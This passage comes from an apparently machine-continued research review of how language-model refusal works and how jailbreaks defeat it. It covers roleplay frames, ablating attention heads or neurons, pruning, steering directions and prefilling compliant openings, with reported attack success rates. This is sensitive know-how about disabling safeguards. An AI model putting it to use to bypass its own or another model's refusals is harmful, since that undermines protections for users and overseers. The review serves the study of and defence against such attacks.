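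The same caution applies to Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and compared the pair with and without a roleplay frame. They measured how much of the original difference between the harmful and harmless averages survived inside the frame. If the difference is (3, 4) without the frame and (1, 0.5) with it, the surviving share along the original direction is

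(1 × 3 + 0.5 × 4) / (3² + 4²) = 5/25 = 0.2

When roleplay overturned a refusal, this share stayed high at the request's tokens but fell where the reply begins. It fell further when the model complied than when it still refused. Roleplay text before the request could have lowered the signal at the request's tokens but mostly did not, and text after the request could not have affected it.

Chowdhury and colleagues then reversed some of the internal changes that roleplay had produced just before the reply, and refusals returned. Those changes therefore help cause compliance.

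They also found that part of a roleplay frame can have little effect alone but a large one when combined with other parts. A threshold can produce this even if each part lowers the refusal margin by the same amount. Suppose a request has a margin of 5 and each of two parts lowers it by 3. At a temperature of 1, the chance of refusal falls from 99% to 88% with one part and to 27% with both. The second part seems to have a much larger effect only because the first has already brought the request closer to the threshold.

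### Activity that survives in the middle layers

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, searched individual attention heads for a signal of harm that survives jailbreaks. From about 10,000 attack attempts on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, they kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but complied with the attacked version, which left 378 pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

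In each model, about 20 attention heads contributed to the refusal direction on plain harmful requests but contributed much less under jailbreaks. Most were in the first four layers. When Yin and colleagues suppressed eight of these heads on harmful requests without a jailbreak, the attack success rate rose from about 0% to 95% in Llama-3 and 82% in Llama-2. Suppressing about 20 random heads raised it to only 4% and 10%. The success rate followed an S-shaped curve as they suppressed more heads. A threshold on the heads' combined contribution would produce this shape, but this curve too is an average over many requests.

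Another group of heads, mostly in layers 5 to 12, stayed active under attack. The average strength of head activity in the middle layers fell from 0.397 to 0.222 in Llama-2 and from 0.0086 to 0.0062 in Llama-3, leaving 56% and 72% of the original strength. Yin and colleagues take this as evidence that jailbreaks bypass the model's recognition of harm without erasing it.

Yin and colleagues measured this activity along a refusal direction, yet it persisted when the model stopped refusing. Their measurement may have mixed harm and refusal. Chua and colleagues found that in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, the harm and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12, the layer from which Yin and colleagues took their direction for Llama-3.

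But there are other reasons why the surviving activity is poor evidence that the model recognised harm. The averages ignore sign, so a head pushing against refusal counts as much as one pushing towards it. A fall of 28% to 44% could also take a request below the threshold. Most importantly, the surviving heads and the suppressed heads responded alike to the tokens of the harmful request, but the jailbreak's own text suppressed one group and excited the other. The surviving activity may therefore be a reaction to the attack's framing rather than to the harm in the request.

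A detector based on a wider set of such components scored 0.976 out of 1 on the SALAD-Bench test set with Gemma 2B, while the model's own refusals scored 0.270. The detector could have achieved this by recognising attacks rather than harm. Testing it on harmless requests inside the same frames would show whether it responds to harm.

### Whether the type of jailbreak explains the disagreement

Chua and colleagues compared three types of jailbreak in one experiment. They projected successful prompts onto the harm direction at the end of the request and the refusal direction at the end of the template. In a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they found a different pattern for each type:

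| Type of jailbreak | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | High | Low |
| Rewriting the request | Low | High |
| Code obfuscation | Low | Low |

Persona framing fits a broken link between the harm and refusal signals, and code obfuscation fits a weaker harm signal. Rewriting fits neither explanation, because the model complied even though its refusal signal was high. The refusal signal in that layer may not decide the reply, or it may rise because of some other property of rewritten prompts. Elsewhere, Chua and colleagues describe successful attacks as suppressing the refusal direction, which doesn't match this case.

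So the type of jailbreak explains part of the disagreement, but not all of it. Mann and colleagues found that fictional framing weakened the harm signal, while Chowdhury and colleagues found that the signal survived roleplay, a similar kind of jailbreak. However, Mann and colleagues measured the signal just before the reply, and Chowdhury and colleagues measured it at the request. Both results make sense if the harm signal starts out strong and weakens before it can affect the reply.

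Differences in wording could also explain much of the table. A persona frame can leave the harmful request intact, whereas rewriting and code obfuscation replace many of its words. A classifier based on word counts would probably rank the three types the same way. Running one on the same prompts would show how much the harm signal captures beyond vocabulary.

When Chua and colleagues read activations during the reply instead, the harm signal returned strongly for persona framing and rewriting, and moderately for code obfuscation. The model apparently detects harm in its own reply even when it did not detect it in the prompt. However, they took each group's reading at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the recovery look as strong as possible.

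They then trained models so that the harm and refusal signals rise together, both in the prompt and during the reply. Average attack success fell by a factor of about 4.7 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and over-refusal did not increase. This improvement would be expected if a broken link between the signals causes many jailbreaks. However, the training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which could have produced some of the improvement.

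### Refusal that uses only part of what the model knows

The link between harm and refusal may be incomplete even without a jailbreak. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* tested this in OLMo-3 with 42 pairs of closely matched requests that call for opposite moral judgements. It copied part of the activation from one request in a pair into the model's run on the other, then measured how far this moved two internal signals, one for refusing and one for judging the request morally wrong. It expressed each shift as a share of the shift produced by copying the whole activation.

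The copied part was confined to a set of directions that separate moral from neutral text. Adding more of these directions kept changing the judgement signal, but the refusal signal soon stopped responding:

| Directions copied | Effect on judgement | Effect on refusal | min(0.25, judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

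The last column is the paper's formula for refusal:

refusal effect ≈ min(ceiling, judgement effect)

Refusal follows judgement up to the ceiling of 0.25 and then stays flat. Copying the harm direction alone had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, about the same as copying all sixteen directions. The paper concludes that OLMo-3's refusals depend on a narrow harm signal and hardly at all on the model's other moral knowledge. About three-quarters of what affects refusal lies outside the moral directions.

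The clipped curve is not good evidence of a threshold. Its horizontal axis is the number of directions copied, so it does not show what happens as a request becomes more harmful, and four points are too few to tell a sharp corner from a gradual levelling off. The gap between judgement and refusal is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for one measure of it, −0.07 to 0.39, includes zero.

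A narrow harm signal would explain why OLMo-3's refusals barely rose in the same paper's test with requests of increasing severity. The requests were worded similarly while their purpose worsened, for instance from moving money to avoid a fee to laundering the proceeds of a crime. Suppose each step makes the request much worse morally but raises the harm signal h by only 0.1. With k = 4, T = 1 and a starting margin of −3, three steps raise the margin to −1.8 and the chance of refusal from 5% to 14%. The measured rates are also coarse. Only two of the four levels reached the highest rate, 17%, which is what one refusal in six requests would give. If each level had six requests, the whole pattern depends on two replies.

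In other models, refusal depends on more of the model's information about harm. Llama-3.1-8B refused nine out of ten harmful requests in a comparable test. In the copying experiment, the effect on refusal was 0.85 and the effect on judgement was 0.79, so there was no sign of a ceiling. The harm direction alone gave 0.59. Qwen2.5-7B fell between the two models, but there were too few pairs to tell whether it has a ceiling.

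Before layer 16, Llama also seems to turn perceived harm into a refusal that later evidence of harmlessness cannot easily undo. At layer 16, copying in activity from a harmful request strengthened the refusal signal, but copying in activity from a harmless one did not reliably weaken it. In earlier layers, the harmless activity did weaken it.

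## A gate and amplifier circuit between detecting harm and refusing

If a model can detect harm and still comply, some part of the network must connect detection to refusal. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, searched for that connection in three small open models: Qwen3-8B, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B. Frank proposes a circuit in which one attention head in the middle of the network acts as a gate. It responds to sensitive content and writes a signal that later heads, the amplifiers, turn into a stronger push towards refusal. Frank uses "gate" loosely, to mean a component whose state influences whether the later push begins. A gate that was strictly open or shut would be a natural cause of an abrupt threshold.

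### Four tests for a gate

Frank tested each model on 120 pairs of prompts. Each pair matched a harmful request or a question about Chinese politics with a control that had the same structure. In one pair, the political question was about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the control was about the Berlin Wall in the same year. Frank found the Qwen gate using the political questions, so it is evidence about censorship, and only by analogy about refusals of harmful requests.

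Output attribution measures how much each head directly raises the scores of refusal words. Frank could calculate each head's share because every head adds its output to the activation, which the model converts into token scores. This test finds heads that affect the reply directly but misses heads that act through other heads. Head 17 in layer 17 (L17.H17), later identified as the gate, ranked only 292nd of Qwen's 1,152 heads.

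Directional intervention changes one head's activation while the model runs. Frank altered the activation along a direction that separates sensitive prompts from controls, then tested whether the model became more likely to give the control's answer to the sensitive prompt. A head with a large effect contains information that matters, but it could be anywhere in the chain. In Qwen, L22.H7 had the largest effect and L17.H17 had the sixth largest. The intervention is stronger than removal because it subtracts five times the head's projection, turning a projection of 1 into −4.

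Activation interchange avoids such artificial values by copying a head's activation from one prompt in a pair to the other. A token's loss is minus the logarithm of its probability. Suppose the average loss per token on the control's answer is 1 after the control prompt and 5 after the sensitive one, a gap of 4. If copying the head's activation from the control run into the sensitive run lowers the loss from 5 to 4.96, the head's necessity is 0.04/4 = 1%. If copying it the other way raises the loss from 1 to 1.02, its sufficiency is 0.02/4 = 0.5%. Frank treats a head with both necessity and sufficiency as a possible trigger, and a head with necessity but little sufficiency as a possible amplifier.

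A knockout experiment tests whether later heads depend on the gate. Frank set the gate head's output to zero, then repeated the output attribution for a selection of later heads to see whether they pushed less towards refusal.

| Model | Gate head | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L17.H17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | L13.H7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
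| Gemma-2-2B | L13.H2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The effects in Qwen are small but unlikely to be due to chance. Frank multiplied necessity by sufficiency, then repeated the calculation on 10,000 versions of the data in which the signs of the effects were random. None of the resulting products reached the real value. However, the interchange test covered only the ten Qwen heads with the largest directional effects, so a stronger trigger could exist among the other 1,142. The knockout result is also only moderately specific. On 20 pairs, removing L17.H17 weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average. Removing random heads from similar depths weakened them by 3.9%, and the most influential random head weakened them by 7.7%.

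A more serious problem is that the loss depends on the answer's subject as well as on refusal. A model asked about Tiananmen Square would assign a low probability to an answer about the Berlin Wall even if it never refused anything. A head that only carried the question's subject could therefore appear both necessary and sufficient. L17.H17 also fits this description, because on sensitive prompts it attends mainly to the politically sensitive word. Qwen also refused few of these questions. In one run, an automated check counted 9 refusals among 120 replies, while two human raters counted 22 and 44. Repeating the interchange on pairs of harmless questions about different subjects would show how much of the effect is unrelated to refusal.

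None of the four tests can detect a step, because each compares a head's normal state with a single altered one. The later heads might start pushing toward refusal only when the gate's output reaches some level, or they might respond in proportion to it. Knocking out the gate would weaken them either way. Scaling L17.H17's output from zero to its normal size in small increments and measuring the later heads at each one would distinguish the two cases. A sudden response is plausible here because the gate head works by shifting its attention to particular words, and a small change of wording can redirect that attention.

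### Replies without the gate

Changes in loss and attribution matter only if they change what the model writes. Frank collected Phi's replies to harmful requests after removing different groups of heads. Two people labelled 198 of the replies, 33 from each condition, without knowing which heads had been removed. They agreed on 194, and a third person settled the rest.

| Heads removed from Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
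|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Gate head L13.H7 | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| Mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

Removing the gate head barely changed the refusal rate, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 8. The gate may contribute a little to these refusals, but it does not control them alone. When ten heads were removed, 11 of the 15 replies that people had labelled in both conditions changed from refusal to non-refusal, and none changed the other way. Gemma was more resistant. After an intervention on all the bands of heads that Frank had selected, 29 of 30 refusals remained, by an automated count.

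Frank concludes that the gate is a trigger and not a self-contained switch. Even this weaker claim is hard to reconcile with the Phi result, because removing the gate should have stopped many more refusals if the amplifiers needed it to start them.

A smooth, additive mechanism would produce about the same numbers without a gate. Suppose Phi's refusal margin starts at 5 and each of the ten heads contributes 0.6. At a temperature of 1, removing one head lowers the chance of refusal from 99.3% to 98.8%, while removing all ten lowers the margin to −1 and the chance to 27%, close to the observed rate of 24% (8 in 33). The group of 26 heads may have had less effect because it included some that reduce refusal, a type that Frank found elsewhere in the same models.

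Backup components are another possible reason. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2026), Prakash, Yeo and colleagues found some in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They searched for sets of sparse autoencoder features whose removal makes a model comply with harmful requests. Of the features they needed to remove, 77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma were inactive on the harmful prompts. Removing these inactive features still had an effect. When they were left in place, the number of requests that succeeded, out of 861, fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Prakash and colleagues infer that these features switch on when earlier ones are removed and restore the refusal.

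A feature that switches on in this way resembles a threshold inside the network, partly because sparse autoencoders, the tool used to measure features, set weak ones to exactly zero. The feature might jump from zero to a positive value while the underlying activation rises gradually.

Frank also checked whether the change in the activation's projection onto a direction separating sensitive prompts from controls could predict which of Phi's replies would change. Its correlation with refusal was 0.43 across all conditions, but −0.09 within conditions, which is indistinguishable from zero. The within-condition figure is imprecise because three of the five interventions left so little variation in the replies, but the relationship should have been clearer if refusal depended on a single cut-off on this projection.

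### A steering curve for political questions

To see how refusal changes with the strength of the signal, Frank steered Qwen3-8B at the layer where it detects sensitive content, just before the gate. The steering direction was the average difference between sensitive prompts and controls. Tiananmen Square was the only one of 15 political topics that the unsteered model always refused. As Frank subtracted more of the direction, the refusal rate on these questions fell from 100% to 0% by α = 35, without ever rising.

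This curve is too coarse to measure steepness. The steering strength rose in steps of 5, and each rate comes from eight prompts, so a single reply changes the rate by 12.5 percentage points. The curve also averages across prompts, so it cannot show how abruptly the model switches on any single prompt. Three language models labelled the replies and tended to miss refusals. A human check raised the estimated refusal rate across all of Qwen's steered replies from 4.7% to 7.9%, so a few refusals may have occurred beyond α = 35.

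Frank then added the direction to the controls, which are harmless questions of the same form. The strength needed to cause refusals differed by topic. At α = 50, the model refused 75% of the controls for Xinjiang and for internal Communist Party politics, and 50% of those for the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. The model did not refuse the controls for Hong Kong and Falun Gong at any strength, and gave slanted answers instead.

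Different starting points could explain these differences even under one shared cut-off, as with Mann and colleagues' prompts. Frank goes further and writes that "routing depends on more than a scalar threshold". The evidence is 17 prompts in which the same keyword produced different projections depending on how the question framed it, and in which the projection did not always match the model's response. This is a small sample, but the slanted answers support the same conclusion, because one cut-off on one number can separate refusals from other responses but cannot also determine whether those other responses are factual answers, evasions or propaganda.

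When Frank re-encoded prompts to make their sensitive content harder to recognise, the gate head had much less influence on the internal signal and the models mostly did not refuse.

### A narrow band of layers

Refusal might pass through a bottleneck that is wider than one head but still narrow. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for one by pruning, which means setting selected weights, the network's learned numbers, to zero. They first pruned weights that support refusal throughout the model, which made it answer harmful requests. They then searched for the shortest run of consecutive layers in which pruning these weights had nearly the same effect. They had decided in advance that a gate should span at most a quarter of the layers.

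They repeated the search for weights that support writing harmful answers. This time, a run of layers counted as successful if pruning it made answers to jailbreaks about as harmless as pruning the whole model did.

| Model | Layers | Shortest run for refusal | Shortest run for harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 5 (layers 11–15) | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 6 (layers 24–29) | None up to 24 |
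| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 7 (layers 40–46) | None up to 32 |

All three runs for refusal lie between about a third and three-quarters of the way through the network. Orgad and colleagues note that the activation experiments of Arditi and colleagues also point to intermediate layers.

Orgad and colleagues also call refusal a gate because it can block abilities that the model still has. After they pruned the weights for harmful answers in Qwen2.5-14B, the model refused 91% of questions about whether a request was harmful, up from none before pruning. When they supplied the start of the reply, the model correctly identified 90% of the harmful requests and 88% of the harmless ones.

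This separation helps explain why a small internal change can have a large effect on the text. If the model keeps the abilities needed for an answer even when it refuses, a slight shift in the refusal margin is enough to replace a stock apology with a full reply.

The contrast between localised refusal and widespread harmful generation may be partly due to the method. For the layer search, Orgad and colleagues used their own technique to select the weights for harmful answers, but selected the refusal weights with an older technique that removes about 2,600 times as many. If the refusal weights are spread evenly, a run covering 11% to 16% of the layers could still contain several hundred times as many weights as the entire set for harmful answers. Pruning sets of equal size would make the comparison fairer.

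Even if refusal does depend on computation in five to seven layers, the signal passing through those layers could still rise smoothly with harm. Orgad and colleagues did not vary the strength of the signal, so their experiment does not show how steep the threshold is.

### Refusal in models without attention

The gate cannot be an attention head in a model that has no attention. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, studied several models that move information between tokens in other ways. One of them, Falcon-Mamba-7B, is a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the text, called a state, and updates it at every token.

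They took a refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B and rotated it to fit Falcon-Mamba's activations. Removing the rotated direction raised the attack success rate from 10.5% to 44.0%, about the same as removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction (41.5%), whereas a random direction gave 9.0%. The same test gave mixed results in two other designs:

| Model and place of removal | Unaltered | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
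|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-6, a recurrent model | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space outputs | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention outputs | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Zamba2 has both kinds of component, and its refusals depended much more on the state-space part. The evidence from RWKV-6 is weaker because the random direction alone had a large effect.

Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that different architectures share one representation of refusal. This is less surprising than it seems, because they fitted the rotation to the two models' activations on the same harmful and harmless prompts, which tends to align the harmful–harmless difference in one model with that in the other. The removal results are more informative, because they show that a single direction can control refusal in a network with no attention heads. Frank's circuit is therefore at most one way of connecting harm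 to refusal.

Falcon-Mamba also has a literal gate, its step size, which sets how much each token changes the state. A probe on the step size separated harmful from harmless prompts with a score of 0.95 (0.5 is guessing), even though the two groups had similar wording. But refusals did not change when Bosco and Srinivasan held the step size constant, so it contains information about harm without controlling refusal.

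Where researchers measure the direction also matters. In Falcon-Mamba, a direction computed from the layers' outputs before they joined the accumulated activations produced coherent refusals. At the same strength, a direction computed from the accumulated activations made the text break down. The first direction worked equally well when added to the layers' outputs or to the accumulated activations. When a steering curve ends in garbled text, the cause may therefore be a poorly estimated direction rather than a limit of the model.

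Bosco and Srinivasan then built their own gate. A probe scores each prompt once, and if the score exceeds a cut-off, the software adds the refusal direction throughout the reply. For one type of jailbreak, this lowered the attack success rate on Falcon-Mamba from 98% to 5%. The gate has a true step at the probe's cut-off because the researchers built it in. The system as a whole performed no better than a rule that returned a fixed refusal whenever the same probe fired.

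### Small sets of neurons

Neurons, the units inside an MLP, are the smallest components researchers have proposed as a refusal switch. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) identified 50 neurons that matter for refusal among the 350,208 in Qwen3-4B, all in the last seven of its 36 layers. Removing them reduced the refusal margin by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them and by 57% on 200 new ones. Removing 50 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

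The replies changed less than the margin suggests. When Liu and colleagues removed the 50 neurons and gave the model 520 harmful requests, the form of the reply changed for 80% of the requests, but only three replies contained harmful help, each with a disclaimer. Most often, the model replaced a stock refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. The neurons seem to control the form of a refusal more than whether the model refuses.

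The choice of labels makes a large difference here. In a smaller test on the original prompts, Liu and colleagues report that removing the same neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance. That test covered only the first 60 tokens of each reply and probably counted warnings as compliance. With only two labels, a change in the reply's template can look like an abrupt switch from refusal to compliance.

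A similar gap appears in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026), which removed 0.1% of MLP activations in eight Llama and Qwen models. The refusal rate fell from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B, but from 90% to 58% in Qwen2.5-3B. The paper interprets the removed components as a refusal gate on top of an otherwise capable model. In the four Llama models, however, refusals fell by 37 to 68 percentage points while a score for harmful compliance rose by an average of only 6%. Many of the new replies apparently offered little harmful help. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) makes the most extreme claim, based on seven Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 models. Its result contrasts with the small effect of removing Frank's gate head.

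Liu and colleagues also removed neurons from Qwen3-4B in order of importance and recorded the margin as they went. On the 200 new prompts, it fell as follows:

| Neurons removed | Fall in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 20 | 40% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 71% |

On the original prompts, a smooth S-shaped curve closely fitted the results from tests of 15 different numbers of neurons. The large drop between 10 and 20 neurons on the new prompts looks more abrupt, but the horizontal axis shows the number of neurons, not the strength of a signal. On those prompts, the second ten neurons may contribute more than the first ten.

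A better test for a switch is whether the neurons' effects add up. If the neurons formed a switch, removing enough of them to turn it off would have a large effect, and removing the rest would have none. In Qwen3-4B, removing all 50 together changed a refusal score by an amount within 4% of the sum of their individual contributions. Some of this additivity is guaranteed, because the model adds outputs in the final layer together before computing its scores. But the result suggests that the last part of the network responds gradually. Any abrupt step in Qwen3-4B would have to come earlier, in whatever activates these neurons.

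In Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, the combined effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects by 11% to 37%, and by more as the number of neurons grew, so components in that model do interact. Removing 50 neurons lowered the margin by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 3 4B but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. Mann and colleagues reported their tipping point in Gemma 3 4B.

Liu and colleagues found a stepwise decline only in a different behaviour, correcting a user's false statement. Qwen3.5-2B did this in 14 of 16 prompts. Removing one neuron lowered the count to 13, and removing a second lowered it to 9. The count stayed at 9 until removing a fifth neuron lowered it to 4, where it remained. Removing the first neuron alone flipped one prompt and removing the second alone flipped two, but removing both flipped five. Liu and colleagues compare this to a phase transition, such as water freezing.

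Additive effects can also produce these results, as with the two parts of a roleplay frame. Removing one neuron may only bring a prompt close to the threshold, and removing the second then takes it across. Recording the margin for each prompt would show whether the margin also jumped or only the labels did.

### What safety training adds

Training could create a refusal gate from scratch or strengthen one that already exists. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compared the refusal direction of a safety-trained model with the nearest equivalent in the model before that training. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.15, ranging from 0.139 to 0.155 across 13 checkpoints from the last stage of pretraining. The paper concludes that later training builds most of the refusal direction from scratch.

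The neurons, by contrast, may already be in place before chat training. When Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after that training, all the weight changes that stood out were in the attention components, and none involved the 50 neurons they had identified. The two findings come from different models but are compatible. Training could create a new refusal signal by changing what the attention heads send to existing neurons. In that case, a head such as Frank's gate would be a likely place for the change.

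Activations also normally vary very little along the new direction, which ranks in the lowest tenth of all directions for variation. This could make a threshold look more abrupt under steering than it is. If natural prompts differ by only 0.1 along the refusal direction, a push of 0.2 is tiny compared with the whole activation but twice the full natural range. Measuring steering strength in units of that natural variation would show whether the model's response is steep or only looks steep because the natural range is small.

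## How the first words of a reply settle the rest

The gates and neurons that researchers have proposed as refusal switches act before the model writes anything. A reply can also become all-or-nothing as the model writes it, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. A small difference in the odds of the first token can then grow into the difference between a complete refusal and a complete answer, even in a network without such a switch.

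### From a 55% chance to a whole reply

Suppose a model's refusal margin on a request is 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the reply opens with "I" (as in "I cannot") 55% of the time and with "Sure" 45% of the time. If 99% of replies continue as they began, then out of 100 replies, about 54 refuse throughout, 45 answer throughout and one changes course partway.

Without this commitment, almost every reply would mix apologies with instructions. If a model wrote ten sentences and each had an independent 55% chance of being a refusal, only 0.3% of replies would be all refusal or all compliance.

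Commitment turns each reply into a full refusal or full compliance, but it leaves the refusal rate at about 55%. A slightly more harmful request still gets only slightly more refusals. The refusal rate jumps only if something else turns the small lead of "I" into a certainty. Greedy decoding does this by choosing "I" every time, and commitment then extends that token into a full refusal.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) collected 36,680 replies from Llama-3.1-8B to open questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. "I" began 99.5% of the refusals and 1.7% of the other replies. By those figures, 87% of the replies that began with "I" were refusals, compared with fewer than 0.1% of the rest. The link between "I" and refusal partly results from the method, because they identified refusals by phrases such as "I cannot".

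Some replies are partial, neither refusing nor fully answering. When Larsen allowed a middle label, 83.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to harmful requests were refusals and 5.9% were full answers, so about two-thirds of the non-refusals were partial. In twenty tries, one request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial replies and 7 answers. Commitment can still apply to partial replies, since a reply that opens with a caveat may settle into a limited answer as firmly as one that opens with "I cannot" settles into a refusal.

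### Tracking the margin through a reply

Park and colleagues followed this process token by token in four models, using three kinds of jailbreak: multi-turn conversations, optimised strings of text and fictional frames. They tested each of the twelve combinations on 60 harmful requests, with greedy decoding.

Their margin compares a list of 26 refusal phrases, such as "Sorry" and "I cannot", with a list of 21 compliance phrases, such as "Sure" and "Step 1". At each position, they averaged the ten highest scores among the tokens in each list and took the difference, which cancels changes that raise or lower all the scores together. In a test on eleven of the combinations, the margin averaged over the whole reply separated successful from failed jailbreaks with a score of 0.79 (0.5 is guessing), while the refusal list alone scored 0.62.

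Before the first token, the compliance list led on average in all twelve combinations, including two in which 95% of the jailbreaks failed. A margin of zero on this measure therefore does not mean a 50% chance of refusal, and the measure is better for comparing replies than for locating a threshold.

Successful and failed attempts differed early in the reply. The average margin between refusal and compliance over the first five tokens distinguished them with a score of 0.77, and the position where refusal first took the lead did so with a score of 0.78. In 40% of failed attempts, compared with only 8% of successful ones, compliance led before the reply began but refusal led on average during it.

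Much of the difference was there before the model wrote anything, since the margin at the end of the prompt scored 0.68 by itself. These scores pool combinations with very different success rates, which can inflate them. When Park and colleagues scored each combination separately, the margin before the first token averaged 0.705 and the first five tokens averaged 0.717, so the opening words added little to what could be predicted from the prompt.

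Howard and colleagues provide similar evidence from sampling. When they resampled Qwen2.5-7B's refusals at a temperature of 2, 43% of the replies departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, yet about 93% of all the replies were still refusals. Even if every non-refusal was among the departures, at least around 85% of the departures must have ended in refusal, so the model's disposition to refuse did not depend on that particular opening.

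Some evidence suggests that the words matter too. In Llama, the margin usually moved one token before the activation's projection onto a refusal direction did, as it would if each written token fed back into the internal state. The relationship was weaker in Mistral and Gemma, and in Qwen it had the wrong sign for two of the three kinds of jailbreak.

### Stopping a reply after five tokens

Park and colleagues turned their measure into a simple rule. If refusal has not led at any of the first five tokens, the software stops the reply and returns a standard refusal. Attack success fell from 39.6% to 13.1% overall, but the effect depended heavily on the kind of jailbreak:

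| Kind of jailbreak (average of four models) | Attack success without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional frame | 57.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimised string | 43.8% | 18.8% |
| Several turns | 17.1% | 17.1% |

Most of the remaining successes with optimised strings came from Mistral, where the rule lowered the rate only from 56.7% to 53.3%.

The rule stopped none of the 41 successful multi-turn jailbreaks. By the rule's definition, refusal must have led at least once in the first five tokens of each reply, yet the models gave harmful answers. Either the word lists picked up something unrelated to refusal, or an early lead for refusal did not commit the model to refusing.

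It is also unclear why the rule does not stop ordinary answers. There is no obvious reason for refusal words to lead in a helpful reply to a harmless question, so the rule should stop it. Park and colleagues report no false stops on plain harmless questions, but they do not explain why. They do note that the margin can waver around zero once a reply is under way, so ordinary answers may cross zero by chance.

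When harmless requests came in the same format as a jailbreak, the rule stopped 46% of the replies, so it seems to respond partly to a request's format, not just its harm. A stricter version, which also required a suspicious margin before the reply began, stopped 12.6% of these replies, but it lowered attack success by only 17.1 percentage points, compared with 26.5 for the original.

### Safety training that acts on the first few tokens

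Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the start of a reply. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models, the versions before chat and safety training.

To test whether the opening words cause the rest, they supplied the first words of a refusal and let the base models continue. The table gives the share of replies to 330 harmful requests that were harmful:

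| Supplied opening | Llama-2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting a base model's replies with a few words of refusal was enough to make the replies mostly safe, even without safety training. Refusals in ordinary text usually continue as refusals, and the base models had evidently learned this pattern. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by making a refusing opening more likely and relying on the learned pattern for the rest of the reply.

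Qi and colleagues found signs that training takes this shortcut. They compared each chat model's next-token probabilities with its base model's along a harmful answer, and the difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later. They call this shallow safety alignment.

The arithmetic behind the shortcut is simple. The probability of a complete harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token:

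P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest | first token)

If training reduces the probability of a compliant answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001, and the probability of the rest given that token stays at 0.9, the whole answer becomes 500 times less likely. But once the first token has appeared, the rest still has a 0.9 chance of following. This is why a model with shallow safety training tends to continue a compliant opening that someone else has written for it.

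Limiting changes to the first tokens of a reply also helped preserve refusals during later training. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 further on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they repeated the training with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens and a weak one on later tokens, the rate rose only to 4.6%.

### Why later tokens learn less

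In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) suggest why training would concentrate on the opening. If a model gives the correct next token probability p, training pushes that token's score upwards with a strength of 1 − p. If the model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 at the start of a refusal, the push is 0.95. By the middle, the next token may be so predictable that p is 0.99 and the push is only 0.01.

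They prove that if later tokens are nearly certain, training leaves their probabilities almost unchanged. Real models only partly meet this condition. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token in a refusal rose sharply after the opening but settled at around 0.5, where training's push on the token is still half its maximum. The argument helps explain why later tokens change less, but not why they would hardly change at all.

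A second explanation, from *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), is that early tokens influence every later prediction, so errors throughout the reply contribute to what the model learns about them. Later tokens have fewer predictions after them, so they receive a weaker training signal.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety testing, cautions that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings and does not show that later training changes only style.

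### What training at later positions has achieved

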